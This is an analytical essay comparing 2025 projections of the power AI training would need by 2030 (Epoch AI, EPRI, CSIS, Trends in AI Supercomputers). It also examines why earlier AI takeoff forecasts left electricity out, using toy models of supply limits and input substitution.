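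Four projections from 2025 estimate how much power AI would need if current trends continued. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates the growth of the largest AI supercomputers, and EPRI's white paper with Epoch AI does the same for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, covers compute, money, data and energy together. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* starts from investment, then estimates how many chips it would buy and how many gigawatts those chips would need.

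| Projection | Date | Method | Power assumption | Result for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | August 2024 | Finds the lowest of four limits: power, chips, data and communication delays | One US developer can get 1–5 GW on one campus or 2–45 GW across many sites | Largest run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| CSIS | 2025 | Extends investment and converts it into chips | No limit | 84 GW for generative AI in the US |
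| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | April 2025 | Extends the growth of leading machines since 2019 | No limit | 9 GW for the leading machine |
| EPRI | August 2025 | Extends training compute, then allows for better chips and longer runs | No limit | 4–16 GW for the largest run |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | 2025 | Extends the power used by the largest runs | No limit | About 10 GW for the largest run |

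### How Epoch AI estimated the available power

In 2024 Epoch AI considered a training run on a single campus and a run spread across the country. It expected that a single campus could get 1 to 5 GW by 2030. At the time, the industrial sites that used the most power, such as aluminum smelters, drew about 1 GW at most. The chief executive of the utility NextEra had said that American sites for a 1 GW data center existed but that it would be hard to find one for 5 GW, the size of a campus that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning.

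Epoch AI estimated that 1 to 5 GW could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Compute varies thirtyfold across that range and power only fivefold, mostly because Epoch AI allowed runs to last from two to nine months. Run length therefore matters almost as much as power supply. A 5 GW campus would perform about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days and would need more than 300 days to reach 2 × 10²⁹.

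Epoch AI estimated that one developer could get about 8 GW for a training run spread across many sites. It started with the roughly 40 GW of capacity in all American data centers and assumed 15% annual growth, which gives about 90 GW in 2030. It then subtracted the power needed for websites, cloud storage and other non-AI work, which was about 37 GW and would reach about 60 GW if it grew 8% a year. That left 30 GW for AI, ten times as much as AI had at the end of 2023.

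Next, Epoch AI estimated one developer's share of the 30 GW. It used chips as a guide, because data on who owned chips were better than data on who had power. Google appeared to own the most, with the equivalent of 0.4 to 1.4 million H100s out of a world total of 1.5 to 3.5 million at the start of 2024, and Epoch AI put its share at about 33%. It also assumed that the developer could use 80% of its capacity for training. The reasoning was that serving last year's model takes about as much compute as training it did, so if training grows fourfold a year, the new model can have four parts of the total for every one that serves the old. Together, these steps give

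(90 GW − 60 GW) × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW.

This estimate is sensitive to the assumed growth rates because it depends on subtracting non-AI demand from total data center capacity. If capacity grew 20% a year instead of 15%, the 2030 total would rise by less than a third, to about 120 GW, but the power left for AI would double and the developer would get about 16 GW. At 10% a year, the developer would get only about 3 GW. If capacity grew 15% a year but non-AI demand grew 11%, the top of the range other forecasters expected, the developer would get about 5 GW. Epoch AI published a range of 2 to 45 GW for a distributed run, which it converted into 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

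The 15% came from demand forecasts. Dominion, the utility in Northern Virginia, planned for 10–15% growth a year, another Virginia utility expected 17%, and Goldman Sachs projected 15% for the country. Epoch AI used these forecasts of expected growth to estimate how much growth was possible, and said its figure was probably too low as a result. Dominion's data center demand had grown 24% a year between 2017 and 2023, and builders were planning 32% growth in North American capacity for 2024 and 2025.

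Later counts suggest that the estimate was low. On Epoch AI's path, American AI capacity would have grown 47% a year, from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's later estimates imply about 24 GW for the AI chips running worldwide by then. If half were in the United States, the share EPRI assumed, the country had about 12 GW, nearly twice as much as on the path. Uptime Intelligence's much lower estimate of AI power use would put the United States roughly on the path.

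The 80% share for training looks too high. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI reports that developers had been using 60–80% of their compute for inference, which leaves 20–40% for training. The largest training runs each used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while they were in progress, about a tenth of the 26% that one developer could use under the 2024 estimate. Using 26% of 30 GW would mean turning away customers or delaying other research, which the estimate doesn't account for.

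### What power cost the projection

Epoch AI calculated a separate limit based on chip supply. It expected production of AI chips to grow 30–100% a year, in line with plans for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. After dividing the chips among developers and setting some aside for inference, it arrived at a central estimate of 100 million H100 equivalents for one training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The estimates ranged from 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents, or 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

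Epoch AI assumed that chips in 2030 would be four times as efficient as the H100, so each H100-equivalent would need about 425 W instead of 1,700 W. A hundred million H100-equivalents would still draw about 43 GW, more than the 30 GW that Epoch AI expected to be available for all AI in the United States. It expected one developer to get 8 GW, enough to run about a fifth of them.

The overall answer was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Dividing the chip limit by this figure shows roughly what power cost the projection:

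9 × 10²⁹ ÷ 2 × 10²⁹ = 4.5

When training compute grows fourfold a year, a 4.5-fold increase takes about 13 months. If the central estimates are right, a forecaster who accounted for chips but not power would expect the largest training run possible in 2030 to arrive about one year too early.

Even with the power limit, projected training compute kept up with the existing trend. Without the limit, developers could have been about a year ahead of the trend in 2030. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-4, which used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2.

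The one-year figure is much less certain than it looks, because the ranges overlap heavily. Epoch AI meant each range to have an 80% chance of containing the true value. Power allows 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP and chips allow 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰, so the ranges overlap from 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³⁰. On a logarithmic scale, the overlap covers about two-thirds of the power range and three-quarters of the chip range. If the two ranges are treated as independent bell curves on that scale, chips are the tighter limit about one time in four.

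The estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP also reflects limits other than power. Epoch AI drew thousands of random values for each limit and took the lowest each time. Sometimes the lowest was the limit from training data, which could stop a run anywhere from 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Delays in passing signals between chips would rarely matter, since they allow at least 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If all four limits are modeled with the same bell curves, removing power raises the median about fourfold. That is again roughly a year of growth, so the simple division was a reasonable approximation.

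Epoch AI's simulation also links longer training runs with faster growth in power supply. Epoch AI's reason is that developers would train for longer if power were scarce, but that implies longer runs when power grows slowly. The simulation therefore tends to combine scarce power with short runs and plentiful power with long ones, which makes the range of possible training runs wider than it should be.

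The chip estimate covers worldwide production, while the power estimate covers only the United States. A developer who can train partly in the Gulf states or Malaysia has more power available than Epoch AI counted, although splitting a run between continents would be harder than splitting it between states. Epoch AI noted that developers might prefer other countries and that Chinese providers had installed more than 1,000 GW of generating capacity in a decade. Counting foreign power would reduce the 13 months.

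### The power that the trends would need

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* makes the simplest of the later projections. The leading machine in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 MW, and the power needs of leading machines had been doubling every 13 months. If that growth continued, the leading machine would need about 1 GW in June 2027, 2 GW in June 2028 and 9 GW in June 2030.

This projection implies about the same compute per gigawatt as Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 6 GW. The 2030 machine would have a top speed of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If it ran for seven months at 40% of its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, as Epoch AI assumed, it would do about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is 1.5 times as much compute for 1.5 times as much power, so the two projections differ in the size of the machine.

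The researchers then asked whether developers could build it. The two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of the world's production in 2030, depending on how fast output grows. The hardware would cost $200 billion and the buildings perhaps $90 billion more, which seemed affordable given what companies had already announced. The researchers thought 2 GW in 2028 was likely feasible, but 9 GW in one place would run into severe problems with permits and equipment, so they expected developers to train across several sites. The 9 GW still listed in their table is what the trend requires, not what they expected a single site to have.

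Limits on run length could raise the power requirement further. The longest training runs had been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and at that pace they would last about 16 months in 2030, which is longer than is worthwhile. If runs stop getting longer, training clusters will have to grow faster than they have in the past to keep training compute on its trend.

The power used by the largest training runs had grown 2.2-fold a year since 2018. EPRI expected growth of 2.6-fold a year, mainly because it assumed that the length of runs would increase more slowly than before. It projected that the largest runs, which used about 100 MW in early 2025, would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

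In EPRI's lower projection, power grows 2.2-fold a year. With the same gains in efficiency and run length, that would support compute growth of about 3.6-fold a year, compared with 4.2-fold in EPRI's main projection. After five years the largest run would have less than half as much compute, a delay of about six or seven months. EPRI presented the lower projection as what might happen if developers can't keep lengthening their runs and don't make up for it with bigger clusters. It did not derive the projection from a shortage of electricity.

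EPRI said it had not modeled limits on the power supply. It warned that 10 GW runs might not be feasible by 2030, even for a developer that spread them over several regions, and that the upper end of its range was less likely to be achievable. It also thought fourfold growth in compute would almost certainly end by the 2030s. If power needs doubled every year, the power needed for a run would rise from 100 MW in 2025 to 100 GW in 2035.

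EPRI projected that all AI in the United States would need more than 50 GW by 2030. One of its methods extends the growth in installed chips and gives 60 GW. Another is based on how fast chip production could grow and gives 70 GW. These figures are about twice the 30 GW in Epoch AI's 2024 estimate. A developer that could use 26% of this power would have 13 to 18 GW and could train a model with roughly 4 to 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would close more than half of the gap between the power and chip limits. But this calculation assumes that utilities will meet the forecast demand, and developers who want 60 GW might get only 40.

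In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI assumed that the power needed for the largest training run would keep growing 2.1-fold a year and concluded that it could reach about 10 GW by 2030. Starting from 100 to 150 MW in 2025, that growth gives 4 to 6 GW after five years and 9 to 13 GW after six, so the 10 GW estimate fits the end of 2030 better than the beginning.

Epoch AI also expected the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. If the starting point is Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the 2030 run would use 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, two and a half times what Epoch AI had called feasible a year earlier. At the efficiency and run length Epoch AI assumed in 2024, such a run would need 15 GW. The compute and power figures come from separate trends and are not quite consistent.

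Epoch AI nevertheless became more confident about power. It wrote that it saw "no impediment to scaling on trend until 2030" from power, though it still listed energy and chips among the credible reasons for a slowdown. It was confident mainly because developers could spread training across several data centers. It also argued that if a few large sites ran short of power, developers would shift some effort from training to inference, which is easier to distribute. AI would then keep improving, but less of the improvement would come from larger training runs.

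### CSIS and the power that money would buy

CSIS began by projecting investment, as the older forecasters did, but then estimated how much electricity that investment would require. It considered three scenarios for the investment boom that began after ChatGPT, each modeled on an earlier boom. In the shortest, based on the dot-com years, the boom lasts two years. In the next, based on the personal computer, it lasts five years and fades in 2028. In the longest, based on the spread of electricity, steel and engines in the late nineteenth century, it lasts at least eight years.

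In the longest scenario, investors spend a total of $2.35 trillion by 2030. CSIS calculated the megawatts built each year by dividing that year's spending by the cost of adding a megawatt of AI capacity, and assumed that equipment is retired over five years. The capacity added each year rises from 3 GW in 2024 to 39 GW in 2030, which is more than the grid operator PJM expects its peak demand to grow over six years. Total power for generative AI in the United States rises from 4 GW to 84 GW, about the Texas grid's record peak demand when CSIS was writing.

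CSIS's projection depends heavily on how it expected chips to change. It assumed that the cost of an H100's worth of computing would fall by 48% a year, while the power it needs would fall by about 25% a year, from 1,400 W in 2024 to 249 W in 2030. A dollar spent on chips in 2030 would therefore buy hardware that draws nine times as many watts as in 2024. Epoch AI had expected watts per dollar to double, which is closer to how prices have moved since. CSIS's estimate of 84 GW is too high, but by much less than this difference suggests, because CSIS also counted buildings and cooling, whose cost rises with power capacity.

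CSIS probably underestimated spending. Amazon alone planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, though not all of it on AI or in the United States. That is more than 9% of what CSIS expected the whole industry to spend by 2030 in its most aggressive scenario. Its dot-com scenario, in which the surge would have been ending around the time CSIS published, has already proved wrong.

The 84 GW is well above EPRI's 50 to 70 GW and almost three times Epoch AI's 30 GW for the same country and year. Epoch AI estimated how much power the grid might be able to spare, while the other two figures are estimates of how much the industry might want. CSIS's total of 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP is also hard to compare with other forecasts because it covers the whole industry. It is 35 times the largest training run that Epoch AI thought possible, but no single developer would have access to all of it.

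CSIS concluded that capital markets could finance the boom and that TSMC could make the chips with 15–50% of its output. It considered electricity the most serious obstacle, but none of its three scenarios shows investment slowing because of a power shortage. The scenarios differ only in how long investors stay enthusiastic, so CSIS did not estimate how much a power shortage would reduce compute.

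### The largest sites in 2026

By September 2026, the largest AI data center in operation was xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 MW according to Epoch AI. If the 300 MW of March 2025 had doubled every 13 months, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumed, the largest machine would have needed about 780 MW by then. Colossus 2 was also close to the 1 GW that the paper projected for June 2027, nine months later, and to the low end of the 1 to 5 GW that Epoch AI had expected of a single campus by 2030.

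A site of 946 MW could power about 550,000 H100s. In 100 days, running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of their top speed, they would do about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is roughly four times the compute used for Grok 4 and about twice the late-2026 level on Epoch AI's trend toward 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Newer chips would do more. The largest site therefore had enough power to keep the largest run on trend, at least if xAI was willing to use most of the site for one run.

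Colossus 2's record is also weak evidence about the rest of the industry. xAI relied on its disputed gas turbines at Southaven. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was supposed to reach 1.2 GW in 2026, with 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to EPRI. In April 2026 it had 0.3 GW running. Finishing on schedule would have required quadrupling that in about eight months, so much of the site may not open until 2027.

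Other planned sites are larger. EPRI lists a campus of about 2 GW that Amazon was building for Anthropic, reportedly with enough capacity for one very large training run, and a Meta campus in Louisiana of more than 2 GW. The record stays on trend if one site reaches 1 GW by mid-2027 and one reaches 2 GW by mid-2028, so several of these projects could be late as long as one opened on time.

Growing from 946 MW to the 6 GW that Epoch AI associated with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 2.7 doublings. At one doubling every ten months, the recent pace for the largest sites, a single site would reach 6 GW around the end of 2028. At one every 13 months, it would take until the summer of 2029. Each doubling is harder than the last because it adds more capacity, and the final one would add 3 GW, more than three times what xAI had built at Colossus 2. A 6 GW site would also be larger than any single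 campus that Epoch AI thought likely by 2030. Developers would therefore probably have to train one model across several sites to keep to the trend after about 2028.

### Whether anyone moved a date

None of these five projections gives a date for human-level AI or postpones it because of power. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI explains why it gives no date. Researchers can extrapolate the growth of compute, but they don't know how much compute general intelligence would require, and the available tests may miss the tasks that AI finds hardest.

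The 13-month gap can still serve as a rough correction to forecasts that assume human-level AI needs a certain amount of training compute and that the largest runs will grow as fast as chip supply allows. If compute is growing fourfold a year, cutting the available compute by a factor of 4.5 means a developer reaches that amount about 13 months later. A forecast that the largest runs will follow the historical trend needs no correction, because Epoch AI's power limit is no lower than the trend.

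The same cut would cause a longer delay if compute were growing more slowly. If compute only doubled each year, making up a factor of 4.5 would take just over two years. If developers could no longer afford larger clusters and had to rely on better chips, compute would grow perhaps 1.4-fold a year, and making up the cut would take about four and a half years. EPRI expects fourfold growth to end by the 2030s, so a power shortage that delays a forecast by one year in 2030 could delay it by several years if it lasts into the following decade.

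## What the omission shows about how the models are built

The forecasters who left electricity out did so because of how they wrote their equations, and the same equations would also have left out a shortage of transformers or memory chips. They multiplied spending by FLOP per dollar, paid little attention to inputs that cost little, and modeled new capacity with growth rates that included no delays. These shortcuts are reasonable as long as no input runs short quickly.

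### Money and supply

Multiplying a budget by FLOP per dollar gives the right answer only if sellers can fill the order at that price. They can when one company rents a few thousand chips, but they may not be able to when a whole industry doubles its spending in a year. Suppose suppliers deliver 10 GW of working capacity one year, and buyers then double their budgets. If suppliers can raise output by only a quarter, buyers get 12.5 GW and pay 60% more per gigawatt. A forecaster using last year's price would predict 20 GW.

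Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* handles this problem for chips by treating "dollars spent on compute" as a count of chips and ignoring any rise in their price. That is a good fix, but a count of chips doesn't show whether there is a building with the power to run them.

Epoch AI took a different route in *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation by AI might change the economy. In GATE, compute gets more expensive the faster the world adds to it:

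*price paid ÷ list price = [(1 + ax)^χ − 1] ÷ (χax)*

Here *x* is the compute added in a year as a fraction of existing compute, *a* sets the strength of the effect, and χ (chi) sets how steeply costs climb. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With illustrative values of *a* = 1 and χ = 3, adding half as much compute as already exists costs 1.6 times the list price, adding an equal amount costs 2.3 times, and adding three times as much costs 7 times.

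Epoch AI justifies the steep costs partly by citing the 1.6 to 2.2 years it takes to build a chip factory. GATE therefore represents a delay as a higher price. This is more realistic than a constant price, but in the model anyone who pays seven times as much can still have the compute now. In practice, a developer can't get a transmission line this year at any price if the utility hasn't chosen the route.

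### What a small share of the cost tells a forecaster

Cottier and colleagues found that electricity was about 9% of the hardware and energy cost of training leading models. The total electricity bill is also small compared with investment. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that electricity for AI in the United States will cost roughly $23 billion in 2028, based on 326 terawatt-hours at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, while Amazon alone planned to invest nearly ten times that amount in 2026.

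In a competitive market, an input's share of the cost indicates how much output changes when the supply of that input changes slightly. If electricity is 9% of the cost, losing 1% of it reduces output by about 0.09%. This rule holds only for small changes, and the effect of losing half the electricity depends on whether anything can replace it.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is high when a buyer can easily use more of one input to make up for less of another. Take a developer with one unit of chips and one unit of power, just enough to run them. If chips could easily replace power, output might follow the rule

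*output = chips^0.91 × power^0.09*

If nothing can replace power, output equals the scarcest input:

*output = min(chips, power)*

A rule in between, with an elasticity of 0.5, is *output = 1 ÷ (0.91/chips + 0.09/power)*. Electricity can be 9% of the cost under all three rules, but they give very different results when power runs short:

| Power available | Easy substitution | Poor substitution | Scarcest input |
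|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 94% | 92% | 50% |
| 10% | 81% | 55% | 10% |

To make up for losing 90% of its power, the developer would need 26% more chips if chips can easily substitute for power, and about nine times as many if they substitute poorly. If the scarcest input alone limits output, no number of chips would be enough.

The scarcest-input rule is nearly true for a data center that is already running. Operators can slow their chips a little to save power, but a data center with a tenth of its electricity will not do 81% of its work. Over several years, developers can also buy more efficient chips, train for longer, or build their own turbines. The right rule therefore depends on how much time the developer has to adjust, which the cost share does not measure.

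### Growth rates without lead times

To estimate how quickly the world could make more chips, Davidson assumed that the number of fabs could double in the time it takes to build one, which he put at two to five years. He considered this doubling rate aggressive. It gave him growth of 14–35% a year, one of the ranges behind his central figure of 22%. These are continuous rates, so 22% compounds to about 25% over a year.

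At that rate, the number of chips nearly doubles in the three years after investors recognize AI's potential. But if a fab takes three years to build, one ordered on the first day makes no chips until the end of that period. The growth rate instead adds capacity steadily throughout those years. The difference matters little in a 20-year forecast but a great deal for a takeoff that may last only three years.

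Long lead times cause the worst shortages when demand grows faster than expected. If utilities order equipment expecting AI's demand for power to grow 1.47x a year, but developers turn out to want 2.2x, supply covers only 67% of demand after one year (1.47 ÷ 2.2), 30% after three years and 13% after five. Those are the levels supply would reach before utilities could correct the mistake if new capacity took one, three or five years to build. Had the utilities expected 2.2x and been able to build that fast, they could have ordered early enough to avoid a shortfall whatever the lead time. The investors in Davidson's model suddenly realize how much AI is worth, which would create this kind of unexpected demand.

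Davidson did include a long delay in one part of his model. He assumed that chip design improves with the total research done so far, and a jump in annual research spending raises that total only gradually. He calculated that FLOP per dollar would take more than ten years to reach its new growth rate. A delay in power supply would have been easier to model.

### A toy model of the limit

How soon a developer runs out of power depends on how much it uses now and how fast its needs outgrow the supply:

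*years to the limit = log(1 ÷ share of available power in use) ÷ log(compute growth ÷ (supply growth × efficiency growth))*

Suppose a developer's largest training run uses a tenth of the power the developer can get. This is roughly realistic, since the largest runs used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity, while Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that one developer could use 26%. If the power supply grows 1.47x a year, the rate in Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for American AI, and efficiency improves 1.28x a year, the compute that the available power can support grows 1.88x a year.

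If the developer's compute grows 4x a year, its power needs grow by a factor of 2.13 a year relative to the supply, and it reaches the limit in about three years. After that, its compute can grow only 1.88x a year. The table also shows how long the developer would take to reach 1,000 times today's compute, an example of a milestone in a takeoff forecast.

| Compute growth per year | Years until the limit | Years to 1,000x without the limit | Years to 1,000x with the limit | Delay |
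|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.9 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| 4x | 3.1 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 10x | 1.4 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 4.3 |

When power is limited, all three developers reach the milestone at the same time, because the power supply determines the date. The forecaster who expected the fastest growth therefore makes the largest error. Cotra's 2020 inputs have compute growing about 1.87x a year from 2025, just under 1.88x, so on her path the developer never reaches the limit.

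An input that grows slowly doesn't limit the total until the developer has used up the slack. Some people estimate a bottleneck by applying the slowest input's growth rate to the total. In this example, that would cut compute growth to 1.88x from the first day, which would be wrong for three years.

The results depend heavily on the supply figure, and American AI capacity has probably grown faster than 1.47x a year since 2023. Faster supply growth delays the limit much more for a developer on a steady trend than for one making a sudden jump. If supply grew 2.2x a year, as fast as the power used by the largest runs, a developer growing 4x a year would take 6.6 years to reach the limit, but one growing 10x a year would still reach it in 1.8 years.

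Davidson describes such a jump, in which one company might make a deal with TSMC or Nvidia to buy most of a year's chips and use them for a training run 100 times as large as any before. If we start from Grok 4's 170 MW and allow for a year of efficiency gains, a run of the same length would need about 13 GW. There might be enough power for the chips, but it would be at the sites where other buyers had planned to install them, so the company would have to rent those buyers' buildings and split the run among them.

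A second problem comes from measuring progress in FLOP per dollar. This causes no trouble on Cotra's path, where a dollar of computing always draws about the same number of watts. But Davidson thought that heavy research spending could eventually make FLOP per dollar grow 2.4x a year. If energy efficiency kept improving at only 1.28x a year, the watts drawn by each dollar of chips would nearly double every year. That is probably too pessimistic, because engineers short of power would work harder on efficiency, but a forecaster who tracks only FLOP per dollar cannot foresee the problem.

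### Takeoff through software

A developer who gets more out of the same chips needs no more power, so a takeoff driven entirely by software could avoid the power limit. Davidson's model relies heavily on software at the end. In most of his simulations, the world could run ten billion human-level AI systems less than two years after training the first one, because AI would be speeding up research on both chips and software.

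At the efficiency of an H100, those systems would need 17,000 GW. Chips four times as efficient would reduce that to about 4,250 GW, still more than 40 times the 100 GW or so that EPRI projects for AI worldwide in 2030. Closing that gap in two years without extra power would require hardware and software efficiency together to improve more than sixfold a year. Davidson expected software to improve about 1.4x a year from human research spending alone, so AI systems doing research would have to provide most of the difference.

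Whether they could depends on how far AI researchers can substitute for the compute they need to run experiments. Suppose the number of researchers grows 100-fold while the compute for experiments grows only 1.88-fold. If research can grow only as fast as its scarcest input, it speeds up 1.88-fold. If researchers and compute substitute for each other and count equally, it speeds up by the square root of 100 × 1.88, or nearly 14-fold.

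*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In the main estimate, the two are strong substitutes, so AI could speed up its own development without much more compute. According to the paper, compute could still be the bottleneck if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest models. Four companies are a very small sample for settling this. The paper's equations also assume that the elasticity stays constant, while a takeoff would push the ratio of researchers to compute far beyond anything in the data.

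AI systems that do research also run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) analyzes what happens when better algorithms lead to more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. This loop can weaken if there is too little compute to run experiments, to run the AI researchers themselves, or to train them to be more capable. A power shortage could cause all three problems at once. Software could still keep improving if researchers learn enough from small experiments, but nobody has shown that they can.

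### Models that include physical inputs

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds AI computing as a new sector to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), a long-run model that climate researchers use to project energy supply, land use and emissions. GCAM calculates the demand for FLOP from economic growth and prices, and the sector's electricity use is that demand multiplied by the energy per FLOP.

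In the baseline scenario, energy per FLOP never improves, and American AI data centers use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, or roughly 48 GW and 95 GW on average. The 2050 figure is about a tenth of the country's electricity. Varying how strongly demand for AI responds to its price changed electricity use by no more than 5%. Raising the growth in demand for AI from 2.5% to 3.5% for each 1% of economic growth increased mid-century electricity use by about 150%.

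If users hardly cut back when power gets more expensive, the price has to rise enormously during a shortage before demand matches supply. Where regulators don't allow such prices, utilities have to ration power by making people wait.

GCAM models the supply of electricity, which Cotra's model does not, but it includes no AI takeoff. Its baseline fixes energy per FLOP, so AI computing grows at the same rate as its electricity use and only doubles between 2030 and 2050. By comparison, developers have recently been increasing training compute fourfold a year. Kim and colleagues also left local grid constraints, which were the main cause of delay in Virginia and Texas, for later work.

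GATE does include an energy limit, set by how much heat computers could release without overheating the planet. Epoch AI allowed computing to use 1% of the solar energy that reaches Earth, at the best efficiency that current chip technology could theoretically reach. That gives 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, about 300 million times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could do. Computing at that rate would use about 1.6 million GW, more than 3,000 times average American generation. A limit that high matters in the very long run but has no effect on a forecast for 2030. *GATE* notes that modeling still faster economic growth would probably require further limits, including one on available energy.

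The most detailed treatment of physical inputs is a series of calculations, posted online by a researcher in 2026, of how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. The calculations use government *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from every other industry, for 398 kinds of American goods and services. Each product requires inputs in fixed proportions, so a shortage of any one input limits output, as in the scarcest-input rule. The researcher added robots and AI computing to the list, including the electricity they use.

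Even with fixed recipes, the economy could double in about 14 months if factories ran at the pace of a national emergency, or in about nine months if they never stopped. These figures assume that everyone reinvests all output and that mining takes twice as much equipment as it does now. If people consumed part of the output, doubling would take a little over two years at the emergency pace. Switching from fossil fuels to solar panels with batteries, or to nuclear power, would also slow growth.

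Growth is this fast because factories can make nearly every input, including power plants. A shortage of electricity therefore lasts only as long as it takes to build more capacity. But the calculation assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and other structures, which corresponds to about a year of construction. A new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight years. The results also describe an economy that has already shifted toward mining, metals and machinery. The researcher thinks that shift would take several years, which is when bottlenecks would matter most to a takeoff forecast.

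### The case for the older models

Davidson's defenders can rightly argue that, for the world total, his model already had a physical limit. His continuous rate of 22% means about 25% more chips each year. If each chip also draws about 1.2x as much power each year, total demand for power grows about 50% a year. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth in the power supply for American AI at 47% a year, so adding that supply to Davidson's model would have changed very little.

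It worked only because his chip forecast was too low. The amount of computing power buyers add has been growing about 2.5x a year, which means power demand growing about 1.9x a year even after efficiency gains. Davidson had noticed that sales of AI chips were growing faster than his estimate, but thought this was probably because they were taking factory space from other chips, which couldn't go on forever. He was right about the cause, but there was much more space left to take than his growth rate allowed for. Slow growth in the number of chips also wouldn't stop one developer from gathering a large share of them in one place.

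No model can list every input. Even the input-output tables combine millions of products into 398 groups, and Epoch AI says that GATE leaves out the supply of training data. But a forecaster can check an input without modeling it. The check for power takes two lines, one to multiply the projected FLOP by the energy per FLOP and one to compare the result with the largest existing power supply. Lohn and Musser did the same kind of check for chips in 2022 by comparing their trend with the number of accelerators in the world.

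A stronger defence is that the scarce input keeps changing. Developers were short of advanced packaging in 2023, power in late 2024 and 2025, and memory in 2026. A forecaster who had added only electricity in 2020 would have missed two of these three shortages. GATE's rising price of compute handles this better because it doesn't require knowing which input will run short. But this generality meant Epoch AI had to choose a single cost curve to cover all inputs, which it justified mainly with evidence about chip factories.

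The last objection is that adding power to the models now relies on hindsight. In 2020 the largest training run drew about 2 MW, and a forecaster had hardly any data for estimating how much power AI could get. A simple guess would have been a 1 GW ceiling, about what the largest aluminum smelters use. On Cotra's inputs, a training run reaches 1 GW between 2031 and 2034, depending on how long it lasts, so the ceiling would not have changed her forecast for 2025 or 2030. It would also have been too low for later years, since xAI had a 946 MW site by September 2026 and other companies were building larger ones.

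A forecaster could instead have projected power directly. If power had grown 2.2x a year from 2 MW in 2020, the largest run in mid-2025 would have drawn about 100 MW, compared with an estimated 170 MW for Grok 4. With chips improving 1.28x a year and runs getting 1.2x longer, training compute would have grown about 3.4x a year, from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ and Cotra had forecast 4 × 10²⁶, so her model, which left out power, came closer, though partly by luck. The 2.2x rate also comes from data researchers collected later.

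A power limit would have been more useful when Cotra revised her forecast in 2022. At her new price of compute, the training run she projected for 2025 would have needed about 1.3 GW, while the largest runs in 2022 drew a few tens of megawatts. A forecaster who calculated this would have had good reason to doubt that anyone could build such a site in time. A guess that a developer could get at most 500 MW by 2025 would have lowered the projection from 3.8 × 10²⁷ to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is still three times too high, because developers also spent less than Cotra expected and paid more for each FLOP.
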